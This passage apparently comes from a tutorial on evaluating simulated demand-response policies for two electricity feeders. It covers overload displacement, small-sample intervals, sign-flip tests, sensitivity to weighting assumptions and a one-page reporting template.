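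Policies 1 and 2 did harm in seeds 3 and 5, for different reasons. In seed 5, A had no overload, but both policies acted anyway and caused one. In seed 3, A needed relief, but there was only 5 MW to spare in hour 2 and on B, so overload rose from 10 to 15 MWh. A paired outcome table that records only whether harm occurred would list seed 3 as unresolved and would not show this increase.

Policy 3 can't increase total overload on any evening in this model, because each megawatt-hour it postpones removes one megawatt-hour of overload from hour 1 and adds at most one to hour 2. Policy 3 is also never worse than policy 1. When A's excess is below 20 MW, policy 1 postpones energy that wasn't causing an overload, which can't reduce overload in hour 1 but can add to it in hour 2. When the excess is above 20 MW, the additional energy that policy 3 postpones removes at least as much overload as it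 adds.

This argument is much stronger evidence than the count of zero harmed seeds. With only six seeds, that count alone is compatible with a policy that does harm on up to 39 percent of evenings.

### What six seeds cannot show

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reduction per evening (MWh) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Standard error | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 95 percent interval | −7 to 17 | −6 to 16 | 2.6 to 17.4 |
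| *p*-value from a sign-flip test | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Seeds needed to detect a reduction of 5 | 42 | 35 | 16 |

The interval is the mean plus or minus 2.57 standard errors. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because six values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends this kind of interval for small samples that are roughly normal. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, tends to give intervals that are too narrow with fewer than about eight seeds.

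The intervals for policies 1 and 2 include zero, so six seeds aren't enough to show that either policy reduces overload on average, or that the two are equally good. Their totals match, which makes their average difference zero, but the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −7.4 to 7.4 MWh. That is too wide to call the policies equivalent, even if the utility treated differences of up to 5 MWh as unimportant.

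The sign-flip test assumes that if a policy made no difference, each reduction would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six seeds have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, and the *p*-value is the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For policy 3, four patterns qualify, because flipping the zero in seed 5 changes nothing, so *p* = 4/64, or 0.06. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the policy's 95 percent interval excludes zero. The arithmetic already establishes the direction of the effect within the model, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

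With few seeds, a difference may not be statistically significant even when every seed favours the same method. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same test to three paired seeds that all favoured one method, and the two-sided *p*-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Meng and colleagues used eight seeds, for which the smallest possible value is 2/256, or 0.008.

Sharing the same demand made the results for policies 1 and 2 less precise. The evenings with the largest overloads on A tended to have more room in hour 2 and on B, so overload was often low under these policies when it was high under the baseline. With independent evenings, the standard error would have been about 3.7 for both policies, but the analyst can't report that figure because the branches shared their evenings. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found the more usual pattern, a positive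 correlation between branches, in a simulated economy with 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and in one comparison pairing made the interval for income per person a tenth as wide.

The last row of the table uses Krishnamachari's approximation for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent level:

number of seeds ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the reductions ÷ smallest reduction worth detecting)².

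For policy 1, that is 8 × (11.4 ÷ 5)², or about 42 seeds. The standard deviation comes from only six values, so the right number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 250. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds in any case. Testing rare evenings takes far more, since six seeds have only a 6 percent chance of including a one-in-a-hundred heat wave.

### The verdicts and what would change them

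Policy 1 displaced some of the overload to other times. It reduced overload by 30 MWh over these six evenings, but a benefit on average is unproven. The utility has little reason to choose policy 1 if it can run policy 3 instead.

Policy 2 displaces part of the risk to another place. The reduction is the same, as is the doubt about the average, but the policy also causes overloads for B's customers they wouldn't otherwise have had.

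Policy 3 is a real improvement in this model, although a seventh of its local gain came from shifting the problem elsewhere. A policy with full knowledge of demand could have removed the last 10 MWh by using both hour 2 and feeder B.

In these verdicts, a megawatt-hour of overload on B counts the same as one on A. If overload on B counts twice as much, policy 2's net gain falls from 70 − 40 = 30 to 70 − 2 × 40 = −10. The policy then helps in two seeds and does harm in four. The verdict changes at a weight on B of 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75. The other two policies don't affect B, so their results stay the same.

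The analyst can judge whether a weight of 2 is realistic by looking at what customers lose in a power cut. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) publishes values for this loss, and network businesses that have to apply them should use the current set from 18 December 2025, according to AER's *Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment* (2025). For households, AER's *2025 Residential VCR segments* (2025) lists values from 25.81 to 57.20 dollars per kilowatt-hour, a ratio of 2.2. But within any one climate zone the highest value is only about 1.5 times the lowest, and a weight of 1.5 would leave policy 2 with a small gain. A weight of 2 therefore seems high for two neighbouring residential feeders, though it could be reasonable if B supplied a hospital. These values measure lost supply, so using them here assumes that an overload is equally likely to cause a power cut on either feeder.

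The verdicts also depend on each postponed megawatt-hour returning as exactly one megawatt-hour of later demand. If it returned as 1.2, as with the cold car batteries, the gain would fall from 30 to 14 MWh for policy 1 and from 60 to 55 MWh for policy 3. The gain would disappear at a factor of about 1.35 for policy 1 and about 2.2 for policy 3. *Situationally Aware Rolling Horizon Multi-Tier Load Restoration Considering Behind-The-Meter DER* (2025) warns that after a long outage, reconnected load can surge to several times its normal level and overload healthy feeders, because thermostats and motors start together. An hour's postponement should have a milder effect, but the utility should measure it before relying on policy 1.

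Another weakness of policy 3 is that the controller must know A's excess before hour 1 begins. If its forecast were always 5 MW too high, it would postpone too much and the gain would be 50 MWh. If the forecast were always 5 MW too low, some overload would remain in hour 1 and the gain would be 45 MWh. Both gains are still larger than policy 1's 30 MWh.

As with the street's transformer, total overload may not be the best measure of damage, and Hirth notes that transformers tolerate short overloads. Policy 3 also does best when measured by the largest overload, which is 20 MW under the baseline, 15 MW under policies 1 and 2, and 5 MW under policy 3.

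### A one-page report

The template below draws on two CPUC formats. The first has a row for each hour, with the load expected without the programme, the observed load and the difference. The second, from *Adopted Modifications to Decision (D.) 08-04-050*, adds a standard error, but its summary row covers the average hour of the event instead of the whole day, so a reader has to add up the hourly rows to find how much load returned after the event.

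The other format is STRESS, a checklist for simulation studies. STARS, a project on reusable simulation models, reproduces the checklist, which covers the starting conditions, the length and number of runs, how processes share seeds, and how others can obtain the model. The template adds rows for displacement, cases harmed and the assumptions that would reverse the verdict.

| Item | Entry for the two feeders |
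|---|---|
| Question | Which policy, if any, should the utility use to relieve feeder A? |
| Decision point | 6 p.m., just before hour 1 |
| Actions | 1: postpone 20 MWh. 2: move 20 MW to B. 3: postpone only the excess over 100 MW |
| Baseline | Do nothing: all demand stays on its own feeder and at its own time |
| After the decision | No further decisions; other demand is the same in every branch |
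| Harm | MWh above 100 MW, with equal weight on A and B |
| Horizon and boundary | Hours 1 and 2; feeders A and B |
| Starting state and replay check | No postponed demand waiting; a second baseline run from the snapshot again gives 70 MWh |
| Random events | Six seeds, fixed in advance; same demand in all branches; no runs excluded |
| Local result | A in hour 1: from 70 to 0 MWh under every policy |
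| Full result | From 70 to 40, 40 and 10 MWh |
| Displacement share | 0.57 (to hour 2), 0.57 (to B), 0.14 (to hour 2) |
| Seeds helped / harmed / unchanged | 4/2/0, 3/2/1, 5/0/1 |
| Mean reduction and 95 percent interval | 5 (−7 to 17), 5 (−6 to 16), 10 (2.6 to 17.4) MWh per evening |
| Largest overload | 20 MW under the baseline; 15, 15 and 5 MW under the policies |
| What would reverse the verdict | Policy 1: postponed energy grows by more than 35 percent. Policy 2: overload on B costs more than 1.75 times as much. Policy 3: postponed energy more than doubles |
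| Not tested | Rare heat waves, random forecast errors, actual equipment damage |
| Verdict | 1: partial displacement, average benefit unproven. 2: the same, with harm moved to B's customers. 3: improvement, size uncertain |
| Next step | Run policy 3 with at least 16 new seeds and realistic forecasts |
| Data and code | Demand for all six seeds appears in the first table; the rest is arithmetic |
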